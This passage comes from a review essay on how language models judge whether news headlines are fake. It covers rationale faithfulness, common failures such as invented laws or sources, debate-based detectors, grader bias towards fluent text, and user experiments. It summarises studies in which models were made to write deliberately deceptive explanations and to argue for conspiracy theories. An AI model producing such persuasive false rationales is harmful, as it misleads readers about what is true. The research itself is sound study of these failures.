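1 − [log P(verdict | three strongest steps) − log P(verdict | whole rationale)].

Suppose the whole rationale gives the verdict a probability of 0.90. If the three strongest steps also give 0.90, the multiplier is 1. If they give only 0.45, it is about 1.69. The method therefore favours rationales that need their weaker steps to support the verdict. Wang and colleagues intend this as a penalty for redundancy, but it fits poorly with their remark that people usually need only a few key pieces of evidence. A short list of decisive facts would often help a reader of headlines more than a long chain of steps that each contribute a little.

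Training on the selected rationales did improve the verdicts. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 83 percent accuracy on four collections of news items. The same model averaged 76 percent when trained on all the rationales with correct verdicts, about three times as many, and 58 percent when trained on labels without rationales.

Better verdicts do not establish that the trained model's reasons are faithful. The researchers had Qwen3-235B grade the finished rationales for misleadingness, informativeness and readability, and the trained 4B model scored about as well as Qwen3-32B. These grades mainly measure how convincing and useful the text is, and Qwen3-235B had also written some of the rationales used for training. The researchers did not test whether the model depends on its own reasoning steps, which would require removing those steps and asking for the verdict again.

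In one of their examples, the trained model correctly labelled an article about coral bleaching real but gave a bad reason, explaining that the article's statistics and quotations came from 2016 and 2017. The article came from a collection that contains only items published after January 2024. It described a bleaching event that had begun the previous year and compared it with the record from 2017.

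#### More checks and more "fake" verdicts

Wang and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models call too much news fake because they check too many things. On the coral article, gpt-oss-120b flagged an extreme-sounding figure of 99.7 percent and the informal phrase "very very severe", and judged the article likely fake.

Suppose each independent check of a true article has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and a single alarm is enough for a "fake" verdict. With four checks, the model would reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent, of true articles. With 15 checks, it would reject 54 percent. The rationale would be faithful, because the alarm it cites did decide the verdict, but the rule that one alarm is enough would be at fault.

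The researchers present this as a general problem of strong reasoning models, but their results include an exception. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better on real celebrity news than on fake, with F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.54 on a balanced set, so it leaned towards "real". The models they compared also differ in much more than the number of checks. Cutting some of the checks from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and asking it to finish would test the explanation directly.

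### The missing test on headlines

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that changes one cue in a set of headlines, records a model's real-or-fake verdicts, and checks whether its rationales mention the cue. Tests that insert a word and look for it in the explanation mostly use material other than headlines. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, applies such a test to three datasets about common sense and the logical relation between sentences.

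Zhou and Zhang came closest to testing this with their reworded Chinese headlines. A positive version lowered the severity ratings by 0.34 to 0.52 points, and the researchers asked every question five times, which would help separate the effect of wording from chance. They also checked whether the models had information about the events and found no sign of it for 11 of the 30 real ones. But they asked for ratings instead of verdicts, and did not examine whether the models gave the wording as a reason. A model that rated a headline as more misleading because of an angry verb might have given the verb as its reason, which would have been faithful and arguably good.

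A design from outside news would improve on searching the rationale for a word. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns explanations of a model's behaviour into claims about specific edits to the prompt. A claim counts as true if the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is at most 15. For headlines, a claim might be that removing the outlet's name changes how often the model answers "fake". These thresholds make the answers clear, but they leave out moderate influences, which may be the most common.

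*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for someone with the same occupation but a different race and marital status, so anyone relying on the explanation would have guessed wrong. However, the paper argues that self-explanations generally help to predict behaviour, so this failure should not be taken as typical.

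With headlines, the researchers would show people a verdict and its rationale, then ask them to predict the model's verdict if the outlet, tone or political slant changed. Another group would make the same predictions from the verdict alone. If the group with rationales predicted 80 percent of the new verdicts correctly and the other group 65 percent, the rationales would contain information about how the model judges. Equal scores would mean that the rationales, however sensible they sounded, did not help people predict those verdicts. The researchers would need to report each cue separately, because a model whose rationales usually mention outlets but never tone could do well on average even if its verdicts depended on tone.

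## Plausible rationales without foundation

Someone who asks a chatbot about a single headline can check the reason it gives, but cannot run experiments on the model. Many rationales that sound convincing are unfounded, and they tend to fail in a few familiar ways.

### Five ways a convincing reason fails

The simplest fault is an invented fact. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 about posts on the Chinese site Weibo, including one announcing that a Communist Party congress had approved marriage at 18. GPT-3.5 called the post real on the grounds that Chinese law lets people register a marriage at that age. The legal minimum is 22 for men and 20 for women. A reader can't detect the error from the wording of the rationale and has to look up the law. A model can also invent a source, as Meta AI did when it credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers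 to a Le Point report that did not exist.

A rationale can also consist entirely of true facts that have no bearing on the claim. In December 2019, a viral blog post gave the impression that the US Supreme Court had ruled against Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, on impeachment. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, instructed ChatGPT to argue that this was true. ChatGPT wrote that Pelosi had called Amy Coney Barrett an "illegitimate Supreme Court justice" and concluded from the disagreement that the Court had ruled against her. Pelosi did say that, but in 2020, and her objection to a judge's appointment doesn't show that the Court ruled against her.

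Models often treat tone as proof. One Weibo post described, with exclamation marks, how a robot in Russia had saved a girl from a falling shelf. GPT-3.5 rejected it for its "exaggerated, emotive language" and lack of credible sources, but the story is labelled real. The same objection led to the right verdict on a panicky post about maggots in cherries, so tone does provide weak evidence. But GPT-3.5 applied the objection inconsistently. It judged an emotional post about photos of the hurdler Liu Xiang's surgery more likely to be true because such a message would attract attention. It also accepted a false story about American military planes taking test kits meant for Japan, partly because the text was as concise as a news report.

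Improbability is a better reason to doubt a headline, but it often fails for news. Fishermen near Ningbo caught a young wild Chinese sturgeon and released it the next day. When told to use common sense, GPT-3.5 labeled the story fake on the grounds that the species is critically endangered and ordinary fishermen rarely catch one. Both points are correct, but that rarity is also why the catch made the news. The chance that such a report is true depends on how often these catches happen compared with how often people invent them. If local media report one real catch a year and one invented catch every ten years, ten out of eleven reports are true, however rare the fish is.

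Sometimes the analysis is reasonable but the verdict does not follow from it. One claim blamed the Obama administration for the shortage of N95 masks in early 2020. ChatGPT read web reports and wrote that they did not blame that administration alone and that its successor had failed to restock. This suggests shared blame, and the fact-checking site Snopes rated the claim half true, but ChatGPT answered "false". The example is imperfect, because Wang and colleagues criticise the rationale for ignoring what was true in the claim. Still, the analysis was closer than the verdict to Snopes's rating.

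These examples come from 2023 models, but newer models make similar mistakes. In Lai's 2026 study, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected true celebrity stories on the grounds that nobody could verify details of private life or that the genre was untrustworthy.

### "No evidence" as a reason

The reason models give most often for a story being fake may be that it offers no evidence. In *FakeGPT*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 items from nine collections of posts, claims and articles, told it that they were fake and asked why. They condensed its answers into nine reasons, then had it choose among these for further fake items. "Lack of evidence or credible sources" came first in almost every collection. In the Covid-19 collection, emotional bias or misleading intent came first. Informal or vague language usually ranked third, but on FakeNewsNet the model chose it and missing evidence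 almost equally often.

The researchers treat these reasons as characteristics of fake news, but they asked for them only on fake items. A characteristic suggests that an item is fake only if it is more common in fake items than in real ones, and nearly all headlines lack evidence. Suppose that half of all headlines are fake, and that 95 percent of fake headlines and 90 percent of real ones cite no source. The absence of a source would then raise the probability that a headline is fake from 50 to only 51 percent. The rationale would be true and sound responsible, but it would give the reader almost no help in identifying fake headlines. Some explanations were even less informative, such as "Fake news because the claim has been debunked", with no mention of who had debunked it or how.

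Huang and colleagues then added the list of reasons to the prompt to see if this improved the verdicts. With two labels and equal numbers of real and fake items, accuracy rose in 11 of 12 tests, for example from 61 to 65 percent on FakeNewsNet. It fell slightly on PolitiFact claims that came with background information.

The improvement does not show that the reasons are good. GPT-3.5 had been accepting too many fakes, and the researchers write that the list also makes it more likely to answer "fake". That shift alone could have raised accuracy when half of the items were fake. On an ordinary news feed, where most items are real, it could lower accuracy.

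### GPT-3.5's reasons and its verdicts

Hu and colleagues examined whether GPT-3.5's reasons were better than its verdicts. They tested it on Weibo posts and on English articles from GossipCop, and compared it with BERT, a small language model they trained on thousands of labelled items from the same collections. BERT read at most 170 tokens of each item, which is far more than a headline. The table shows macro F1.

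| Model and prompt | English articles | Chinese posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.568 | 0.676 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot with reasoning | 0.666 | 0.677 |
| GPT-3.5, worked examples | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| GPT-3.5, worked examples with reasoning | 0.702 | 0.681 |
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.765 | 0.753 |

Without examples, reasoning helped a lot on English articles but made no difference on Chinese posts, and with examples it lowered the Chinese score. Even with its best English prompt, GPT-3.5 was right on 81.3 percent of the articles, while a program that always answered "real" would have scored 81.4 percent. BERT may also have gained from recognising E! Online's house style.

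The researchers then read the rationales for 500 items from each collection and sorted them by the kind of reason, though a rationale could contain several kinds. They also reran the whole test, telling GPT-3.5 to think only about wording or only about common sense. These are the English results.

| Kind of reason | Share of rationales | Macro F1 on those items | Macro F1 when told to use only this kind |
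|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 71% | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Common sense | 60% | 0.680 | 0.698 |
| Facts | 24% | 0.626 | not tested |
| Other | 8% | 0.704 | not tested |

GPT-3.5's judgments scored lowest in both languages when its rationales appealed to facts, even though these rationales look the most like fact-checking. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was inventing facts, as it did about the marriage age. But only about 120 of the English rationales appealed to facts, so the gap could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 may also have appealed to facts on items that were harder to judge.

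#### Why the researchers blame the combining

Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 can produce useful reasons but is bad at selecting and combining them. Their main evidence is that it scored 0.698 on the English articles when using common sense alone, but only 0.666 when reasoning freely, though it could still draw on common sense. Adding other considerations seems to have made its verdicts worse.

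That is one of four comparisons. Restricting GPT-3.5 to wording alone did worse than letting it reason freely on the English articles, and neither restriction made much difference on the Chinese posts. The researchers also calculated the score of an ideal referee, counting an item as correct if BERT or either restricted version of GPT-3.5 had judged it correctly. The result was 0.878 for English and 0.908 for Chinese, which they take as a sign of how much combining the models could help. But three coin tosses would include at least one right answer 87.5 percent of the time, so those figures are less impressive than they look. A majority vote among the three scored 0.724 on the English articles, below BERT alone.

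#### Rationales as input to a small classifier

The researchers' own system, ARG, leaves the verdict to a small model. GPT-3.5 writes two rationales for each item, one about wording and one about common sense. One copy of BERT encodes the item, another encodes the rationales, and the system relates the two. During training, the system also learns to predict GPT-3.5's verdict and whether that verdict was right. It then weights each rationale and combines them with the item to reach its own verdict.

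ARG scored 0.790 on the English articles, compared with 0.765 for BERT alone. A version trained to imitate ARG, but given no rationales when judging articles, scored 0.778, keeping about half of ARG's gain over BERT.

ARG can also benefit from an unsound rationale. GPT-3.5 and BERT both classified the false story about the test kits as real, while ARG classified it as fake. The researchers found that, in the training data, GPT-3.5 was often wrong when its rationale praised a text's "compact writing style", and they suggest that ARG had learned to reverse the verdicts that such rationales supported. In about a fifth of the cases where ARG corrected BERT, both of GPT-3.5's verdicts were wrong. A person who read the same rationale would have no record of GPT-3.5's past mistakes and might believe it.

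### Arguing for either label

A model can easily argue both ways, as GPT-3.5 did about the post on Liu Xiang's surgery when only the angle in its instructions changed. It called the post real when told to consider the wording, but false when told to consider common sense, on the grounds that hospitals keep patients' records confidential.

L-Defense, the system that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, asks for both arguments outright. It judges short claims with the help of unverified web reports:

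1. Software selects ten sentences from the reports that favour "true" and ten that favour "false".
2. A large model receives the claim, a label and the matching sentences, and explains why the claim deserves that label. It does this once for each label.
3. RoBERTa, which the researchers trained for this task, reads both arguments and chooses a verdict.
4. The user sees the argument that matches the verdict, or both if the verdict is "half true".

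If a model can write a decent argument for either label, its argument for one is not evidence that the label is right. This matters when the verdict comes first, as in the JSON reply to the idling headline, because the model is then arguing for a label already chosen, much as ChatGPT did when the researchers assigned it one.

A model can also give opposite verdicts on the same claim without being asked to. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about each PolitiFact claim ten times, and for 34 percent of the claims at least one answer differed from the others. They asked for one-word answers, so there are no reasons to compare. A user who received a single answer with a rationale would not know that another attempt might have defended the opposite verdict.

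#### Systems that compare the two arguments

Comparing two arguments can still work if the argument for the truth is usually better. On 200 claims from Snopes with three possible labels, L-Defense scored a macro F1 of 0.61, while ChatGPT scored 0.44 when it judged the claims directly. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) extends the method with G-Defense, a system that splits each claim into smaller claims, records which ones depend on others and obtains two arguments about each. It scored 0.64 on the same 200 claims. When the researchers replaced each pair of arguments with one explanation, the score fell by about 0.10. They kept GPT-3.5 as the main model to show that the method did not depend on a newer one, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

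In the 2024 paper, ChatGPT also graded how sound each argument was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Snopes's verdict | Argument for "false" | Argument for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Half true | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| True | 3.92 | 4.45 |

Arguments for the correct side scored higher on average, but arguments for the wrong side also scored close to 4. These averages do not show how often the correct side had the better argument on a given claim, which a reader would need to know.

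Some arguments for the wrong label failed completely. In the 2026 study, GPT-3.5 had to argue that the purpose of the 22nd Amendment was to stop Franklin Roosevelt from being re-elected, but it wrote that this was not the purpose. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble inventing convincing false explanations without solid evidence. But a model can deny a true claim without inventing an explanation. When GPT-3.5 had to argue that no new amphibian had been named *Dermophis donaldtrumpi*, it wrote that there was no such species.

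Arguments from missing evidence are just as easy to produce. ChatGPT correctly judged the Pelosi claim false, arguing that none of the sentences supported it. It used almost the same argument against a true report that lions had killed and eaten a suspected poacher near Kruger National Park in South Africa. The two arguments are about equally convincing to someone who has only the text. ChatGPT also relied on missing evidence when it denied Maduro's capture.

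ChatGPT itself was poor at choosing between the arguments. When it replaced the trained RoBERTa as the judge in L-Defense, it was right on about 39 percent of the Snopes claims, not much better than guessing among three labels. RoBERTa was right on 60 percent with the same arguments. This suggests that RoBERTa had learned to separate good arguments from bad ones by a pattern that readers would not easily notice. The pattern could reflect the quality of the evidence, or something as superficial as how often a phrase occurs.

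A more capable model might write better arguments for the wrong label, which would make comparison harder. In the 2026 study, GPT-4 rated the soundness of arguments against true claims at an average of 4.30 when GPT-3.5 wrote them and 3.57 when the small Llama 3.1 8B did. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason to test current models before using such a system.

#### Wrong reasons on purpose

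Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, used deliberately wrong reasoning as training material. They told Llama 3 70B whether an item was real or fake and asked it for one rationale supporting the correct label and one undermining it. Llama 3 then rated the item's credibility from 0 to 100. If a rationale did not move that rating in the intended direction, the researchers asked for another, up to a set limit. They trained a small model to associate each item with its correct rationale and distinguish it from the wrong one. They then trained a second small model to learn from the first and judge items without a rationale.

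One example is a true headline about the White House lighting up in rainbow colours after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. Llama 3's rationale against the headline was that the report might be politically motivated and lacked concrete evidence. Its rationale in support was that the gesture promoted equality and respect. Neither rationale gives evidence about whether the lighting took place. The selection process could not filter out such rationales, because it tested only whether a rationale changed Llama 3's own rating.

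The final model labelled 85.7 percent of PolitiFact items correctly, compared with 82.5 percent for an ordinary trained BERT and 76.9 percent for Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version trained only on the correct rationales, so it is unclear whether the wrong ones helped. Their higher scores on two Twitter collections are hard to interpret because the researchers grouped rumours labelled "false" with the real items and rumours labelled "true" with the fake ones.

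### What graders reward

Researchers often grade rationales by asking people or another model to score qualities such as informativeness, soundness and readability. These scores can be high even when the verdict is wrong. The table uses the 200 Snopes claims from the 2024 study. People graded explanations for only 30 of them. The first column is calculated from the published recall.

| Source of the explanation | Verdicts right | Soundness, graded by ChatGPT | Soundness, graded by people |
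|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, told the correct label | – | 4.73 | 3.89 |
| ChatGPT, with all the web reports | 45% | 4.62 | 3.38 |
| ChatGPT, with only the claim | 49% | 4.44 | 2.84 |
| L-Defense, using ChatGPT | 61% | 4.41 | 3.52 |
| CofCED, an older system | 51% | 1.93 | 2.47 |

Given all the reports, ChatGPT got more than half of the verdicts wrong, but its explanations scored only 0.11 points below those it wrote when it knew the correct label. L-Defense was right much more often, but its explanations scored lower than ChatGPT's. CofCED was right slightly more often than ChatGPT. Its explanations, which are unconnected sentences copied from different reports, scored by far the worst.

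ChatGPT's grades therefore seem to depend heavily on how well the text reads. The researchers defined soundness as whether an explanation "seems valid and logical". The rationale about the marriage age meets that definition, because Chinese law would support the post if it did allow marriage at 18. The rationale is also short and clear, so coherence and readability scores would not reveal the error either.

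The ten volunteers who graded the explanations were stricter than ChatGPT on the four sets it had written, and distinguished more sharply between them. They ranked L-Defense above both versions of ChatGPT that had to find the answer themselves. But in the 2026 study, five people who graded explanations for 30 claims agreed little on soundness, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed much better on which systems were best overall, scoring 0.69 on a different scale from 0 to 1. Such grades are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether to believe a single rationale.

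Graders can compare a model's explanation with a reference explanation written by a person, but the reference can also be flawed. *Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger et al., 2024) studied explanations of public health claims. On automatic measures, GPT-4 did best when the models were given no examples, but open models matched or sometimes beat it after receiving examples or further training. The human graders' results were less clear-cut and also pointed to possible problems in the reference explanations.

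In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues had Llama 3 models judge 17,856 PolitiFact claims and explain their verdicts. They scored the explanations with TIGERScore, a language model trained to find errors in text without a reference text to compare against. It deducts between 0.5 and 5 points for each error, so a score near zero is best. Larger models did better on verdicts and explanations, and web evidence improved the results.

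TIGERScore is meant to assess accuracy, but without a reference or a way to look things up, it can compare an explanation only with the prompt and what it learned in training. It might miss an invented law for the same reason that the first model produced it. A better check would split the rationale into individual factual statements, look up each one, and then assess whether the true ones support the verdict. The Pelosi argument would still need that last step because its main fact was correct.

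### When a link does not support the text

Links make a rationale easier to check, but the linked page may not support it. For example, a chatbot might reject the headline about fines for idling and link to a real state transport department page that discusses idling but doesn't mention whether the state plans a fine. DeVerna and colleagues' counts of cited sites do not show whether each statement in an answer matched the linked page.

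To test whether sources support a rationale, researchers need to report both the share of links that support their statements and the share of statements that have a supporting link. Suppose a rationale makes four factual statements and gives links for three of them, and two of the linked pages support the statements they accompany. Two-thirds of the links are then good, but only half of the statements have support. A model could improve the first figure by linking only the statement that is easiest to support.

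Even perfect figures would not make the rationale grounded. ChatGPT could have supported its argument about Pelosi with accurate reports of her remark about Barrett, but those reports would have confirmed only the quotation, not that the Supreme Court had ruled on impeachment.

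## What verdicts and rationales do to readers

Even without help, readers on average believe true headlines more often than false ones, because they recognise names, remember events and notice when a story doesn't fit. A chatbot's verdict is useful only if it improves on that. Suppose a reader is inclined to believe a true report about fines for idling, but a chatbot calls it fake, saying that no official source has announced such a fine. This gives the reader an apparent reason to doubt a report they would otherwise have correctly believed, and they may not realise that the chatbot never looked for an announcement.

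An uncertain answer can also do harm. Someone who had dismissed a false headline as absurd may take "it's possible, but I have no information about this" as a hint that the story could be true.

### Measuring discernment

To measure the overall effect on a reader, researchers use discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines the reader believes − share of false headlines the reader believes

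Someone who believes 12 of 20 true headlines (60 percent) and 6 of 20 false ones (30 percent) has a discernment of 30 percentage points. If a warning led that person to believe only 6 of the true headlines and none of the false ones, their discernment would still be 30 points. A warning that reduces belief in true and false headlines equally therefore doesn't improve discernment. When a test has equal numbers of true and false headlines, the share of correct judgments is 50 percent plus half the discernment, or 65 percent in this example.

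### The ChatGPT 3.5 experiment

DeVerna and colleagues used this measure in their headline experiment, published in PNAS in December 2024. They recruited 2,159 people who matched the US population in gender, age, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 headlines, half favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants said whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers kept these groups separate because asking people about accuracy can change what they are willing to share.

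Chance decided whether a participant saw the headlines alone, with ChatGPT's answer underneath, or with a button that revealed the answer. The researchers later added participants who saw fact-checks written by people. ChatGPT gave these verdicts:

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The answers did not improve discernment. Among people who had to see them, discernment was 4.5 points lower than among people who saw only the headlines. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so the experiment does not establish harm on average, but it makes a worthwhile benefit unlikely. Among people who could click a button to see the answers, discernment was 0.3 points lower. Discernment in sharing was less than a point lower in both conditions.

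The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing. The belief gain amounts to about 3.6 more correct judgments per 40 headlines. Most of it came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often.

The comparison between people and machines is unfair, though, because the human checks were always right, opened with a plain "true" or "false", and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. Participants were not told that a person had written the checks, so a chatbot that produced the same text might have done just as well. The researchers also collected these responses in 2024, a year after the others.

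#### Wrong and unsure answers

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, DeVerna and colleagues then compared belief in headlines for each kind of verdict. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, people who saw its answer believed the headline 12.75 percentage points less often than people who didn't. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, people who saw its answer believed the headline 9.12 points more often.

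Those six headlines account for most of the lost discernment. The four true ones contribute 2.6 points (4/20 × 12.75) and the two false ones 0.9 points (2/20 × 9.12). The comparison is randomised, since both groups saw the same headlines, but two headlines are a weak basis for a general rule about "unsure" answers.

ChatGPT's correct rejections of 18 false headlines did not significantly reduce people's belief in them. Its answers made people 11 points more willing to share the three true headlines it confirmed, but also 10 points more willing to share the two false headlines it was unsure about.

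#### People who chose to look

Among participants who had a button to reveal ChatGPT's answer, those who used it were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false than those who left the answer hidden. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines, whatever the verdict.

Participants chose whether to see the chatbot's answers, so these gaps do not measure the answers' effect. About half of the participants looked at nearly every answer, on average 37 out of 40, while the rest looked at seven or eight. Much of the comparison is therefore between people who looked often and people who rarely did. Some may also have clicked on stories they already believed, to have the chatbot confirm them. When people were randomly assigned to see the same answers, belief in the headlines the chatbot had correctly rejected did not rise significantly.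 The 29-point gap therefore probably reflects who clicked and on which headlines, though it also suggests that many people who chose to see a correct verdict ignored it.

### Newer models and better verdicts

In an interview for Dolan's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (2025), DeVerna cautioned that other models or a longer exchange with the chatbot might give different results. A better model would confirm more true headlines, which is where the human checks had their effect, and would give fewer readers an "unsure" verdict.

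*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 705 US adults discussed recent political headlines with chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with web search. Each participant rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each one, and then rated the headline again. The chatbots opened with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cited sources. Although the researchers had given the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant, the chatbots correctly labelled 80 to 91 percent of true headlines and 85 to 91 percent of false ones.

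The table shows the average change in trust. In the first study the researchers assigned the chatbots, and in the second participants chose one.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
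| False headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts helped readers with both true and false headlines. But a wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. A chatbot's political slant made little difference, except when the chatbot confirmed a true headline unfavourable to the reader's side. Readers then gained less trust in the headline if they saw the chatbot as politically distant.

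Better verdicts only partly explain why this experiment found a benefit and the earlier one did not. If ChatGPT 3.5's 40 verdicts had changed trust by the same amounts, the gap in trust between true and false headlines would still have widened, by 0.3 points using the first study's figures and 0.9 using the second's. The participants must also have responded differently, above all when the chatbot correctly called a headline false. They had to hold a conversation and could see the sources, which may have made the verdicts more convincing. A five-point scale also registers small shifts that a yes-or-no question misses. And since nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between, some people may have changed their ratings because the set-up seemed to invite it.

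*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) also reports a benefit. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answer questions on the social network X, made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. However, when participants knew which chatbot had written a check, their response depended on their party for Grok but not for Perplexity.

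More capable models can also persuade people when they are wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told several leading models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that a participant was unsure about. Across 3,996 Americans, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative. A later correction reversed the effect. The researchers had permitted the models to lie in these conversations, so the study shows that a model can change a reader's beliefs, but not how often an ordinary fact-check does so.

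Getting a chatbot's help with headlines may also leave people less able to judge new ones on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged pairs of headlines and images, some real and some AI-generated. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percent while they could talk to GPT-4o. By week four, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3 percent lower than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. The researchers had first removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so the gain is what a chatbot that was right about every item might achieve. The decline was measured in a small group, and spotting an AI-generated picture is a different skill from judging a headline's text.

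### What a reason adds to a wrong verdict

When a chatbot explains why it judged a headline false, readers can consider its argument instead of just deciding whether to trust the chatbot. If the verdict is wrong, the explanation could either expose the mistake or make it more convincing.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). They then saw a true-or-false label, with or without an explanation from GPT-3, and could revise their rating. Some labels were deliberately wrong. For these, GPT-3 had written the explanations by completing "This is FALSE because..." for true headlines and "This is TRUE because..." for false ones.

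Wrong labels without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The statistical model includes right and wrong labels but no group without labels, so the figures for labels alone probably overstate the harm compared with giving no verdict. The comparison between wrong labels with and without explanations is more relevant here.

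Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler cause may be that people start out partly right, which leaves wrong explanations more room to change their ratings. For example, a rating of 4 for a true headline can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one.

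Explanations were less persuasive when their conclusions did not follow from their premises. But a valid argument from a false premise, such as GPT-3.5's rationale about the marriage age in China, lacks that flaw. People who did well on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not significantly better protected against being misled. The researchers had selected GPT-3 explanations for relevance and little repetition, so its average output might have persuaded fewer people.

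### Reading an explanation or reading the evidence

A platform could show readers the documents instead of the argument. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two with 80 people, 16 in each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims about Wikipedia topics, and other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and explained its verdict, which was right 78 percent of the time.

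The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged claims correctly 74 percent of the time with ChatGPT's explanation and 73 percent with the passages, compared with 59 percent with neither. They took about a minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim.

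Whether the explanation is worth showing therefore depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *a*, and readers behave as in the table, the explanation beats the passages when

0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) > 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*),

which is when *a* exceeds about 0.70. It beats showing only the claim once *a* exceeds 0.35. With so few participants, these thresholds are rough. They also assume that people would trust a worse model just as much, which they might do if its explanations read equally well. What matters for headlines is that *a* can differ greatly between true and false ones. A model could pass the threshold on average while failing it for true news.

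People who recognized a wrong explanation mostly did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was interred in the Bronx. An invented fact creates no such contradiction, as when ChatGPT argued for the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers by stating that he ranks third. Its opposing argument correctly ranked him fifth, but people who read both still had to guess which was right.

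Explanations look less harmful in more recent work when the evidence is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, on eight fact-checked claims. Two evidence documents were one click away. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used wrong verdicts 39 percent of the time with an explanation and 36 percent without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

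The explanations reduced reading. Participants opened all the available documents 83 percent of the time without an explanation and a little over half the time with one. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked an outside link to the evidence. Warren and colleagues' participants were doing a paid task and had been told that the evidence was reasonably reliable, so someone scrolling through a feed would probably open less. Several participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, even though the researchers had hidden where the documents came from.

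*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a contrasting result from people checking AI-generated answers against a source document. They worked faster with short retrieved passages than with the full text, with similar accuracy. Explanations from a language model also saved time but led them to accept too many errors. Neither experiment used headlines, and in both the relevant documents already existed.

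### Choosing what to show

When someone has already fact-checked a headline, the safest display is probably a short passage from the fact-check, with its source and date, placed before the model's own reasoning so that readers can compare the two. Current practice often falls far short of this. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined Grok's answers to people who asked whether a post on X was true. Only 30 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link, and another 60 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, which readers cannot check.

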